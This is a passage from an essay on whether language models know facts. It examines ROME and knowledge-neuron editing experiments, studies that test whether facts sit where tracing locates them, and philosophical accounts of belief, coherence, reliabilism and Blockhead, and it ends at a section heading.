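ROME is a better test of the thesis than editing neurons, because its edits nearly always produce the new answer. Niu and colleagues used it to change GPT-2 XL's completion of "The capital of Canada is" from "Ottawa" to "Rome". The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". It completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government", so the edit had not clearly removed the old fact either.

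In a second example, they edited the model to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term for toothache.

They followed these examples with larger tests on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The symmetry tests used 703 facts of the form "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and 234 of the form "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". The researchers changed each fact in one direction and then tested it in the other. An edit passed if the answer it implied was now more probable than the original answer. For instance, if an edit changes Canada's capital to Rome, "Canada" should be more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of".

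The synonymy test used 568 statements about people's fields of work. For example, an edit to the model might change the field of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics. The test then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to his being a linguist than a philosopher. The table gives the results in percent.

| Edited statement | Test | GPT-2 XL: edit success | GPT-2 XL: test passed | LLaMA-2: edit success | LLaMA-2: test passed |
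|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of [country] is [city] | Symmetry | 99.79 | 25.17 | 100 | 33.64 |
| [City] is the capital of [country] | Symmetry | 96.37 | 23.71 | 100 | 33.40 |
| [Person] works in the field of [field] | Synonymy | 99.82 | 52.35 | 100 | 58.36 |

Edits that succeed almost every time carry over to the reversed statement in only a quarter to a third of cases. Even this may overstate the edits' effect, because the table doesn't show how often the unedited models already favoured the new answer. In Meng and colleagues' own tests, which used different statements, the unedited GPT-2 XL favoured the false answer in 22.2% of cases.

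The synonymy results are harder to interpret than the label suggests, because "linguistics" and "linguist" are not synonyms. Getting from one to the other takes a small inference about what people in a field are called. The new occupation ranked above the old one in more than half of the cases, which would be surprising if ROME had only made one word more likely.

### The argument and its premises

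Niu and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it depends on these premises:

1. If a layer stored knowledge of a fact, changing what it stores would also change the model's answers to synonymous and reversed statements.
2. ROME's edits change the answer to the edited statement but often fail to change the others.
3. The neurons for facts resemble the neurons for grammar, which follow the company that words keep and not the rules of grammar.
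4. Changing the neurons for a fact or a grammatical choice seldom overturns the model's answer.

They conclude from these premises that MLP layers store token expression patterns and not knowledge. The experiments support the second and fourth premises well, at least for the models tested. The first and third are more open to dispute, and it is unclear how relevant the fourth is to knowledge.

### What a failed edit shows

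Before the edits, GPT-2 XL passed the tests in both examples about facts. Niu and colleagues' poster shows that it completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and recommended a dentist for toothache, tooth pain and odontalgia. The failures appeared only after ROME changed the weights, so they could mean that ROME inserted the new fact badly, which would leave open how the model had stored the old one.

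ROME's design gives a reason to expect the symmetry failure, because the edit targets the key for "Canada" and the prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain that word. Unless the key for "Rome" resembles the key for "Canada", the layer will produce nearly the same output as before and the model will still output "Italy". This would happen however the original fact was stored, even if the model represented perfectly what a capital is.

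The test is also demanding, because to pass it the model has to drop a true and very common statement about Rome because of a single change to a statement about Canada. Someone who heard that Canada had moved its capital to Rome might suppose there was a town called Rome in Canada and still believe that Rome is the capital of Italy. The tests of ROME described earlier count the survival of unrelated facts as a success, so the method's designers had tried to prevent changes of this kind.

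The toothache example is stronger evidence. ROME edits a layer using a key computed at the last token of the subject. If the layer represented "toothache" and "tooth pain" as the same complaint, their keys would be similar and the edit should affect both. It did not, which is some evidence that the layer's keys depend on the words themselves. But this is a single example, and the larger synonymy test does not address the point because it keeps the subject the same and varies the answer.

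Another sign that the edits are crude comes from *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about ROME's limitations. It found that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is more likely to talk about Rome when someone mentions the tower than the original model was to talk about Paris. A well-integrated fact would probably not intrude in this way.

None of this proves that the unedited model stored the original fact as a relation between Canada and Ottawa. It may have learned "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate patterns, since both are common in English text. It would then pass the reversal test without connecting the two. Editing a model is a poor way to decide between these possibilities, and controlling which sentences a model sees during training is more useful.

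The crudeness of the edits is a weak defense of the Knowledge Neuron Thesis, because if a failed edit is poor evidence about the original fact, a successful one may be too.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, investigated whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information about the answer the MLP layers carried at different depths. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and computed a score for each edit:

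rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before the edit) ÷ (1 − p before the edit)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.97, the increase is 0.95 out of a possible 0.98, so the score is about 0.97.

If ROME worked by replacing a fact where the model stores it, the scores should be higher at layers where tracing finds more information. Hase and colleagues found no such tendency. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

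One reason for such a small increase is that ROME's scores left little variation to explain, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The largest gains came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model produce the right answer even when noise obscured the subject.

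Their explanation is that a transformer accumulates information layer by layer, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This matches Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers.

Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing where the network carries information about a fact, and editing as showing where an intervention can best change the output. The results of one need not confirm the results of the other, so the researchers do not conclude that tracing is useless. They studied short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

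A later experiment shows the same thing more clearly, though it isn't about facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, they started with the 16 whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads worked much better than the same edit to 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads encoded truthfulness.

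When Wang and Veitch used further training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the chosen heads lost most of their advantage. Edits to random heads were often as effective, and both kinds of edit came close to matching training across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked just as well. If the same holds for MLP layers and facts, which the experiment did not test, even an excellent edit at a precise location would be weak evidence that the model had stored anything there.

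### Neurons that direct the answer

*Darkness Visible*, the April 2026 preprint by Peter Balogh that compares knowledge neurons to highway signs, gives a different reason to doubt that these neurons store facts. Balogh studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, and identified 27 neurons that seem to control how the layer adjusts the prediction formed by earlier parts of the network. Some favour common words such as "the", and others suppress unsuitable candidates. On average, about seven of the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores for a factual prompt were among these 27.

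This would explain why switching off the high-scoring neurons raised the probability of the correct answer for 17 of the 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 percentage points. The probability fell noticeably for only one prompt. According to *Darkness Visible*, those neurons push the model towards common words, so removing them makes the factual answer more likely.

However, the preprint reports the probability of the right answer but not its margin over other answers. Suppose that switching off the neurons made "the" less likely after "The capital of Canada is". The probability of "Ottawa" would rise, but the probability of "Toronto" might rise too, and the model would be no better at choosing between them. The result shows that these neurons affect whether the model names a city at all, but it is weaker evidence about whether they help select the right one.

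A larger test used 160 factual prompts to measure which words the layer's other neurons, about 3,040 of them, would rank highest if they alone made the prediction. The right word was in the top ten for 18 prompts. These were mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", which the neurons completed with "second". The right answer was not in the top ten for any of the 15 prompts about capitals, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France. This is good evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 Small does not supply the names of capitals by itself.

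Seventeen increases out of 20 is a consistent result for one layer of one small model, but 20 prompts are too few to represent facts in general. The knockout experiment also did not test the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts. *Darkness Visible* accepts earlier evidence that MLP layers in the middle of a network promote correct answers, and it leaves open whether Dai and colleagues' neurons in BERT store facts. It also suggests that ROME changes "routing decisions, not stored facts", but ROME edits a middle layer, so this suggestion goes beyond the paper's experiments.

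The preprint also argues that factual information reaches the last layer through attention. That may be true, but attention moves information that another part of the network has to provide, and that part could still be an earlier MLP layer at the position of "Canada".

### Knowing grammar and knowing facts

If one mechanism handles both grammar and facts, that could suggest that both are knowledge as easily as that neither is. The grammar experiment seems to count against knowledge because choosing between "that" and "those" looks like habit, but linguists commonly say that speakers know the grammar of their language, even speakers who could not state a rule. Niu and colleagues also take their definition of formal competence, "knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns", from Mahowald and colleagues.

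The argument therefore depends on the claim that the grammar neurons follow word frequencies rather than a rule. The evidence is that the plural neuron also affects words such as "scattered". But a single neuron can contribute to several tasks, so its side effects do not show what the whole network has learned. Before the edit, BERT preferred the correct determiner in all 1,000 pairs. A test of whether it had learned the rule would use rare or invented nouns, so that the model could not rely on having often seen the determiner and noun together.

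Extending the conclusion about grammar to facts requires further argument. The neurons for grammar and for facts were similarly concentrated and occupied similar layers, but these similarities do not show what the neurons encode. Dai and colleagues' Dublin example even suggests that more than word patterns is stored, because those neurons responded to more than the two names appearing together.

A critic could reply that knowledge of grammar is only knowing how, and that a model that handles facts by the same mechanism has only a skill in continuing sentences about them. This argument is better than the appeal to a shared mechanism alone, but it conflicts with Ryle's view that knowing a fact is also an ability, and the location of neurons in BERT cannot settle whether he was right.

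### Weak effects and spread-out storage

The small effects of editing neurons, like duplicate storage, are evidence against the claim that a few neurons hold each fact, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model has stored it somewhere. When Niu and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment on LLaMA-2, switching off neurons had less effect than in smaller models. They attributed this to each neuron having a smaller share in a larger network.

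Defenders of the thesis have mostly responded by giving up its strict version, which Chen and colleagues concede may be "too rigid". Their Query Localization assumption also gives attention a role. Niu and colleagues had also called for research on the whole circuit that produces an answer, the MLP layers and attention together. The two groups now disagree less about how the network works than about terminology, and Chen and colleagues still describe the contents of the MLP layers as factual knowledge.

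Niu and colleagues are more optimistic about controlling models than Hase and colleagues, who suggested that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always show how to change its behaviour. They argue that research so far has concentrated too narrowly on MLP layers. They expect a fuller account of the network to make better control possible, once researchers drop what Niu and colleagues call "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning".

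That remark suggests general scepticism, but they explicitly conclude only that the MLP layers do not store knowledge. The network as a whole could still know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, just as a person can know it although no single part of the brain does. Symmetry and synonymy are still reasonable to expect of a model that knows the fact. The fairest way to check for them is to question the unedited model, because editing one matrix also tests the editing method.

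## The view that knowing a fact requires coherent belief

Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada normally has related beliefs, such as that Ottawa is a city, that Toronto is not the capital, and that the Canadian government works mainly in Ottawa. On the view that knowing requires coherent belief, such connections are part of knowing the fact. Whether a model knows it would then depend less on which weights hold the association than on how the association interacts with everything else the model has stored.

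The view combines two claims: that nobody can know something without believing it, and that nobody can have a belief entirely by itself.

### Knowledge, belief and other beliefs

Most philosophers accept that knowing involves believing. In *What is Knowledge*, Zagzebski describes a knower as someone who takes a true proposition to be true. Philosophers usually call this state belief, and she notes that they almost always define knowledge as a form of it.

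*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the belief required for knowledge as full or outright belief, which differs from thinking that something is probably true. Someone with a lottery ticket may be almost certain that it will lose but keep it until the draw because she has not ruled out winning. A model could similarly give "Ottawa" a high probability as the capital of Canada without fully believing that it is.

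In two articles from 1991 and 1992, the philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is merely true belief, with no need for evidence or justification. One objection is that a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Sartwell replied that a guess is not a belief, because a belief requires serious commitment and must be connected to other beliefs. In a passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, he wrote that "no belief stands in isolation" and used the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who has no idea what a prime number is cannot believe the conjecture, even if they can repeat it.

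By this standard, an association that stands alone is not a belief, however strong it is. Suppose an engineer trained a network on the single sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" until it gave "Ottawa" a probability of nearly 1. The network would store nothing about cities, countries or governments, so on Sartwell's view it would not believe anything about Canada.

Dispositional accounts, which define belief by how someone tends to act, also connect beliefs to each other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote two influential versions. Robert Stalnaker defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were all true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly defined it as being disposed to act as if the thing believed were so, given one's desires, needs and circumstances.

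Suppose a tourist wants to see the Canadian parliament and buys a ticket to Ottawa. Her belief that Ottawa is the capital explains the purchase only if she also believes that parliaments meet in capitals. If she thought they met in the largest city, she could still believe that Ottawa is the capital but buy a ticket to Toronto. A single action is therefore not enough to show what she believes, and the same is true of a language model's answer to a single cloze prompt.

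These accounts are hard to apply to a model that only completes text, since it has no obvious desires and can only produce tokens. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead apply them to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that dispositional accounts imply that such agents have beliefs, and that the best candidates for these beliefs are sentences in the agent's memory.

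By contrast, an agent's memory is unlikely to contain a fact such as Canada's capital. The fact would usually remain in the model's weights and affect the agent only when the model writes a plan, such as one for visiting the Canadian parliament. If the stored association reliably influenced such plans in the right way, it would do much of what Stalnaker requires of a belief.

Accounts of this kind may attribute beliefs to too many systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a closely related theory, on which a system has beliefs if an observer can interpret its behaviour as rational, might attribute beliefs to thermometers. Daniel Dennett and others reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. By this standard, completing one cloze-test sentence with "Ottawa" is not enough to show that a model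 has a belief, because word statistics explain the answer just as well. A belief becomes the better explanation when it predicts many different answers that the statistics would not.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could try to test on a language model. The table gives simplified versions, with the philosopher the paper cites for each.

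| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Philosopher cited |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true and the model believes it coherently | Sartwell |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and the belief has a justification | Nozick |
| Knowledge as a basic state | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Williamson |
| Virtuous belief | it is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | Zagzebski |
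| Predictive belief | the model believes it, and the belief leads to correct and relevant predictions | Austin |

Some of these attributions are doubtful. Robert Nozick is best known for the theory in his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that knowledge tracks the truth. On this theory, a person knows that Ottawa is the capital if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but it were still true. The theory has no separate condition for justification. Fierro and colleagues also write that Edmund Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, but Nozick's book came out 18 years later. Gettier was challenging the older idea that justified true belief is enough for knowledge.

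The other problems concern Timothy Williamson and J. L. Austin. Williamson argues that knowledge cannot be analysed into belief and other ingredients, but he also holds that people can know only truths. The "knowledge bank" has no such condition, and Fierro and colleagues explain it with an image from a different philosopher, Jerry Fodor. Austin's essay *Other Minds* is better known for comparing "I know" to "I promise" than for a definition based on prediction. The five definitions are no less useful as tests, but objections to them may not apply to these philosophers.

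### Full and partial coherence

The definitions that bear most directly on stored associations are true belief and predictive belief, because both depend on how one belief relates to others. For true belief, Fierro and colleagues use a demanding notion that they write as "belief⁺". A model has a coherent belief in a statement p if

1. it believes p, meaning that it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives;
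2. it believes every statement q that follows from p;
3. it believes no statement q that implies that p is false.

The model knows p if p is true and the model believes it coherently.

This is much stricter than Sartwell's requirement that a believer have *some* related beliefs. It also implies that a model that knows p knows everything that follows from p. Suppose q follows from p. Anything that follows from q then also follows from p, so the model already believes it. Likewise, any statement that implies that q is false also implies that p is false, so the model cannot believe it. Nozick rejected this result, arguing that someone can know one thing, and know that it implies another, without knowing the other.

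In another respect, the definition is too lenient. Very little of interest follows logically from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" alone. It implies that Canada has a capital, but not that the capital is in Ontario, which also depends on where Ottawa is. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. But playing for the club makes living in the city likely without logically implying it. To cover such cases, the second condition would have to include whatever follows from p together with the model's other beliefs, which would make the condition even harder to satisfy.

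Predictive belief relaxes the requirement in two ways. It considers only relevant consequences, and the model needs to believe only most of them. In the appendix, Fierro and colleagues write the second change roughly as

P(the model believes q, given that q follows from p) > 0.95

For example, if an experimenter lists 200 relevant consequences of Ottawa being the capital, the model must believe more than 190 of them. A consequence may be relevant because it is closely related to the fact or because a particular task depends on it. Which courts sit in Ottawa might be relevant to a lawyer's assistant, and which airport to fly into might be relevant to a travel agent's assistant.

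Some researchers already use similar tests for edited models. After changing a model's answer about which team Messi plays for, they check whether it also gives the right league and country of residence. Fierro and colleagues point out that much of this work tests edited models more strictly than the originals. Researchers often decide which facts a model knows by asking for a single correct completion, and check whether the answer survives rewording only after an edit.

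### The platypus example

To show how the definitions differ in practice, Fierro and colleagues used them to assess whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model always chose its most probable next token. The answers below are shortened.

| Question | Llama-3's answer |
|---|---|
| Are platypuses mammals? | Yes |
| Do platypuses have hair or fur? | They have soft, woolly fur but no hair |
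| Do platypuses lay eggs? | Yes |
| Do mammals lay eggs? | No |

The model believes the original statement and a consequence of it, that platypuses have fur. But if platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, then platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues therefore concluded that the model violates the third condition and lacks coherent true belief. They also concluded that it has predictive knowledge, because most mammals do not lay eggs. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model gave correct reasons for classing platypuses as mammals, so they judged that it also passes the test for justified true belief.

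This may not be a real contradiction. People who say that mammals do not lay eggs usually mean mammals in general, just as someone can say that birds fly without forgetting about penguins. Llama-3's explanation supports this reading, since it mentioned that platypuses lay eggs, unlike most other mammals. The experimenters could have settled the matter by asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs, because an answer of no would have contradicted that explanation.

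They also had to combine two of the model's answers into one belief, that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. If belief means high confidence, a model can believe each of two statements without believing that both are true. A model that is 90% confident in each of two unrelated statements should be only 81% confident in both together. A long enough list of such statements can contain a contradiction even though each one is reasonable to believe.

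The successful result is also weak evidence, because a handful of questions cannot show that a model believes more than 95% of the relevant consequences. A model that believed exactly 95% of them would get 59 randomly chosen ones all correct about 5% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% significance level needs at least 59 questions, with no mistakes. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that a real test would need a large sample, and they present the platypus only as a simple illustration.

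### Why nobody meets the full standard

The main objection to requiring full coherence is that no human believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The axioms of arithmetic entail theorems that nobody has thought of yet. If knowing the axioms required believing all the theorems that follow from them, no mathematician would know the axioms. Even "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" has infinitely many consequences, such as "Either Ottawa is the capital of Canada or the moon is made of cheese", and nobody has considered more than a few of them.

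A defender could say that people believe such consequences implicitly, because they would agree if asked. This reply helps with the cheese example, but not with theorems that take years to prove.

More strangely, the ban on contradictions means that one contradictory belief would prevent a model from knowing anything. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose Llama-3's answers that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs also count together as a single belief. This belief is contradictory, so it implies that Ottawa is not the capital of Canada. Under the full definition, the model would then not know that Ottawa is the capital, and the same argument applies to every other fact. A person with one hidden contradiction among her beliefs would also know nothing.

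The coherence requirement can be restricted to relevant consequences, so that one contradiction doesn't rule out all of a model's knowledge. Fierro and colleagues mention relevance logics, in which a contradiction about one subject doesn't imply statements about an unrelated one. A model's confusion about platypuses would then count against its knowledge of mammals but not its knowledge of Canada.

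Another response is to make the system more coherent. As Fierro and colleagues describe, Kassner and colleagues added a component to a language model that collects the model's stated beliefs and searches for the most consistent combination. In one version, the component gives the model its earlier answers, and in another, it determines the final answer. The result is only approximately consistent because the component checks just a sample of the beliefs' consequences. If the component did make the system coherent, the coherent believer would arguably be the combined system and not the language model, whose weights would be as inconsistent as before.

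### How much coherence is enough

A partial requirement needs a threshold, and Fierro and colleagues offer 0.95 only as an example. It would be odd if a model that believed 191 of 200 consequences knew the capital of Canada while another that believed 190 did not.

One response is that belief comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a woman who sincerely judges that the races are intellectually equal but doesn't consistently act accordingly. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that she believes this or that she doesn't. A model that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada but sends visitors to Toronto to see the parliament might be a similar in-between case. Schwitzgebel also suggests that knowledge does not require belief at all. If so, the model's inconsistent beliefs would not settle whether it knows the fact, and the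 view that knowledge requires coherent belief would rest on a false premise.

Counting consequences also treats them as equally important. A child who has just learned that Ottawa is the capital of Canada may not know which province it is in, but teachers would still say that she knows the capital. If she also thought that Ottawa was a river in Africa, or that Canada had no capital, they would doubt that she had understood the sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". Errors about what a capital is matter more than ignorance of geography. A contradiction, such as agreeing that Toronto is the capital, is also worse than failing to think of a consequence.

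A sensible minimum is therefore the coherence people expect of each other. The model should accept the consequences that anyone who understands the words would accept, and it should reject rival answers. It should also be able to draw simple conclusions when it has the other facts they depend on, though it may miss some. This standard is imprecise, but it excludes the network that learned a single sentence, and it does not require a model to believe every theorem of arithmetic.

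### Whether a belief must be a separate state

The tests so far concern a model's answers, so a model could pass all of them even if no particular part of it corresponded to the belief that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that this would be a serious problem. "Folk psychology" is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and "connectionism" is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks.

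Their argument depends on a claim about what people ordinarily mean by a belief. As *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains, Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", which has three parts:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete. A person can forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and keep most of her other beliefs.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.
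- Beliefs play a causal role. If a tourist believes both that Ottawa is the capital and that it has good skating, it makes sense to ask which belief led her to buy the ticket.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that nothing in certain networks fits this description. They trained a small network to classify 16 simple statements about animals as true or false, then another on the same statements plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, so no separate part of the second network stored the additional statement. Every answer also depended on weights that helped produce the other answers, so it seemed meaningless to ask which stored statement had caused it.

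Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, a result they called revolutionary. Stich later restated the claim in a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, limiting it to certain kinds of connectionist models of belief or memory.

The argument is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to deny knowledge to language models but not to people. If knowing requires believing and a belief has to be a separate state, then a model that spreads each fact over many weights doesn't believe, and so doesn't know, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. But if the brain also spreads each memory over many connections, then by the same reasoning no person knows this either. It seems more plausible that a belief doesn't have to be a separate state.

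Dispositional accounts of belief provide a reason to reject this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that these accounts do not require a believer to have any particular internal structure. A model would believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada if it had the right pattern of dispositions, however its weights produced them. But they also cite an estimate that most philosophers of mind favour representationalism, which does place demands on what goes on inside a believer. Many philosophers would therefore not accept that the right pattern of answers is enough for belief.

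A network can also spread a fact over many weights and still keep it fairly separate from others. ROME's edits change a whole weight matrix, but they mostly didn't change the answers for similar subjects. This doesn't show how the model stored its original facts, but a large model has far more room to keep associations separate than the small network of 1990 had.

This makes the argument from spread-out storage much weaker against large models, at least regarding separateness. The requirement that a belief have content is harder to check. Someone editing a model might be able to remove one association cleanly without knowing whether it represents Ottawa as Canada's capital or only makes the word "Ottawa" more likely.

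### Whether coherent true belief is enough

Even a coherent and true belief may be true by luck. In *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, Aikin (2010) imagines a man named Carl who loves the number three. Carl bets his house on three in a game of Keno, fully convinced that it will win, and it does. His conviction distinguishes his belief from a guess, and the belief might even have fitted well with his other beliefs about the power of three. But Aikin argues that Carl did not know that three would win, because his reasons were terrible.

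Sartwell argued that justification is only a means of reaching the truth, so it can serve as a test of knowledge without being part of it. If justification were valuable in itself, he thought, inquiry would have two goals that might conflict, and the notion of knowledge would be incoherent. Aikin replies that many good things combine goals that can conflict. A good sport, for example, plays well and follows the rules. Cheating sometimes helps a player win, but that does not make the idea of a good sport incoherent. Le Morvan likewise concludes in *Is mere true belief knowledge?* (2002) that Sartwell's case fails.

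Aikin also explains why people sometimes speak as if true belief were enough for knowledge. Carl's dealer won't dispute that he "knew", since only the winning number affects the payout, but Carl's wife might want a better explanation before he bets the house again. Someone who only needs the name of Canada's capital is like the dealer, while someone deciding whether to trust the model's next hundred answers has more reason to care how it came to be right. Reliability is one candidate for what coherence leaves out.

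Fierro and colleagues surveyed researchers about such questions and received 105 responses. About 53 respondents called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), using a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

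| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtuous belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive belief | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Philosophers were clearly less satisfied with true belief than computer scientists were. But the survey did not explain the requirement to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs, so their answers concern true belief in general, not coherent true belief. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this omission may have put some philosophers off. They also suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about predictive belief misled some respondents into thinking knowledge must always serve a user's goal. The survey is therefore poor evidence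 about either definition that depends on coherence.

On more general questions, few respondents objected to the idea that non-human entities can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists), though some may have been thinking of animals. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34% saying yes and 31% no, a difference of about one person. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear.

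Both groups were more open to the idea that language models could have knowledge in theory. Among philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of computer scientists said yes and 21% said no. Only about 34 of the 91 philosophers and computer scientists said yes, so the figures do not support Fierro and colleagues' conclusion that most scholars think language models have the potential to know in some sense. The researchers also recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent either profession.

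## The views that reliable answering is enough and that it is never enough

Many philosophers would say that the Keno player who was certain of the number three lacked knowledge because people who choose numbers his way usually lose. This is the idea behind reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Roughly, a true belief is knowledge if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A reliabilist would ask whether the process that leads a language model to output "Ottawa" tends to produce true answers.

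Sceptics reply that accurate word prediction is never enough for knowledge. Neither view depends on whether the weights encode the relation between Canada and its capital or only which words go together, since a reliabilist can accept the answer as knowledge, and a sceptic can reject it, in either case.

### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and L. A. Paul, in *From task structures to world models* (2024), grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities and contrast with "worldly" knowledge, the more ordinary kind that people have. Paul argued in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026 that a model has instrumental knowledge if it reliably produces true answers by predicting the next word.

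The view that reliable answering is enough can keep the three traditional conditions for knowledge (truth, belief and justification) if it reinterprets two of them. The model's belief that Ottawa is Canada's capital could be its tendency to give that answer, and its justification could be the reliability of the process behind the answer. The model would not need to have reasons or to know that anyone had asked it a question. Some correct answers would still not count as knowledge. For example, a model that output "Ottawa" for every country would be right about Canada only because its one answer happened to fit.

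Whether a process is reliable depends on which cases count, which philosophers call the generality problem. In Petroni and colleagues' test, BERT-large was fairly reliable on relations such as "capital of" but not on facts in general. If it correctly completed a sentence about Canada's capital, the definition of knowledge does not determine whether to judge that answer by the model's record on capitals or by its record on facts in general.

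Paul accepts that models are reliable only in some contexts. This is a large concession if irrelevant text can cut accuracy as sharply as *Illusions of Confidence* reported. A model might then know the capital of Canada after a plain prompt but not after a distracting one. People's abilities also depend on conditions, so this is less odd than it sounds. Someone can judge colours reliably in daylight but poorly under a street lamp, and we would not conclude that she never knows what colour a car is.

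The model's reliability also depends on other people. Its training rewards likely words, whether or not they are true, so it gives the right capital because most people who write about Canada get the capital right. If most of them had written "Toronto", the same training would have produced "Toronto". A reliabilist can answer that a child who learns capitals from a textbook depends on other people in the same way. But the child may come to distrust a book that contradicts her teacher or the road signs, and the reliabilist's conditions do not require a model to do anything similar.

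### A table that answers as well

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges and printing the matching reply. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that Block meant this machine, known as Blockhead, as an objection to the Turing test, in which a computer passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Blockhead is also a problem for reliabilism about language models, because its answers could be as reliable as anyone's, yet few people would say that it knows anything.

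Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models can memorize only a limited amount of their training text word for word, and they produce text that does not appear in it. A table with an entry for every possible prompt would also be impossibly large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones would be too many to list.

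This distinguishes a model from a table that covers every conversation, but not from one that covers only capitals. A table with 100 ways of asking for the capital of each of about 200 countries would have about 20,000 rows, which fit easily in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would answer at least as reliably as the model, so if reliability is enough for knowledge, the spreadsheet knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

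A defender could add a condition on how the system arrives at its answers, for example that it must be able to combine what it has stored in new ways. The spreadsheet would fail this condition, but the defender would have replaced the view that reliable answering is enough with a version of the view that knowledge requires use in inference.

Alternatively, the defender could accept that the spreadsheet has instrumental knowledge. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the word "instrumental" already distinguishes it from human knowledge. But then the claim that a model knows the capital means little more than that it is a dependable source, which many sceptics would grant. The account can help people choose a source without distinguishing models from tables, but it must distinguish them if it is meant to show that a model, unlike a timetable, is a knower.

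### Tools and knowers

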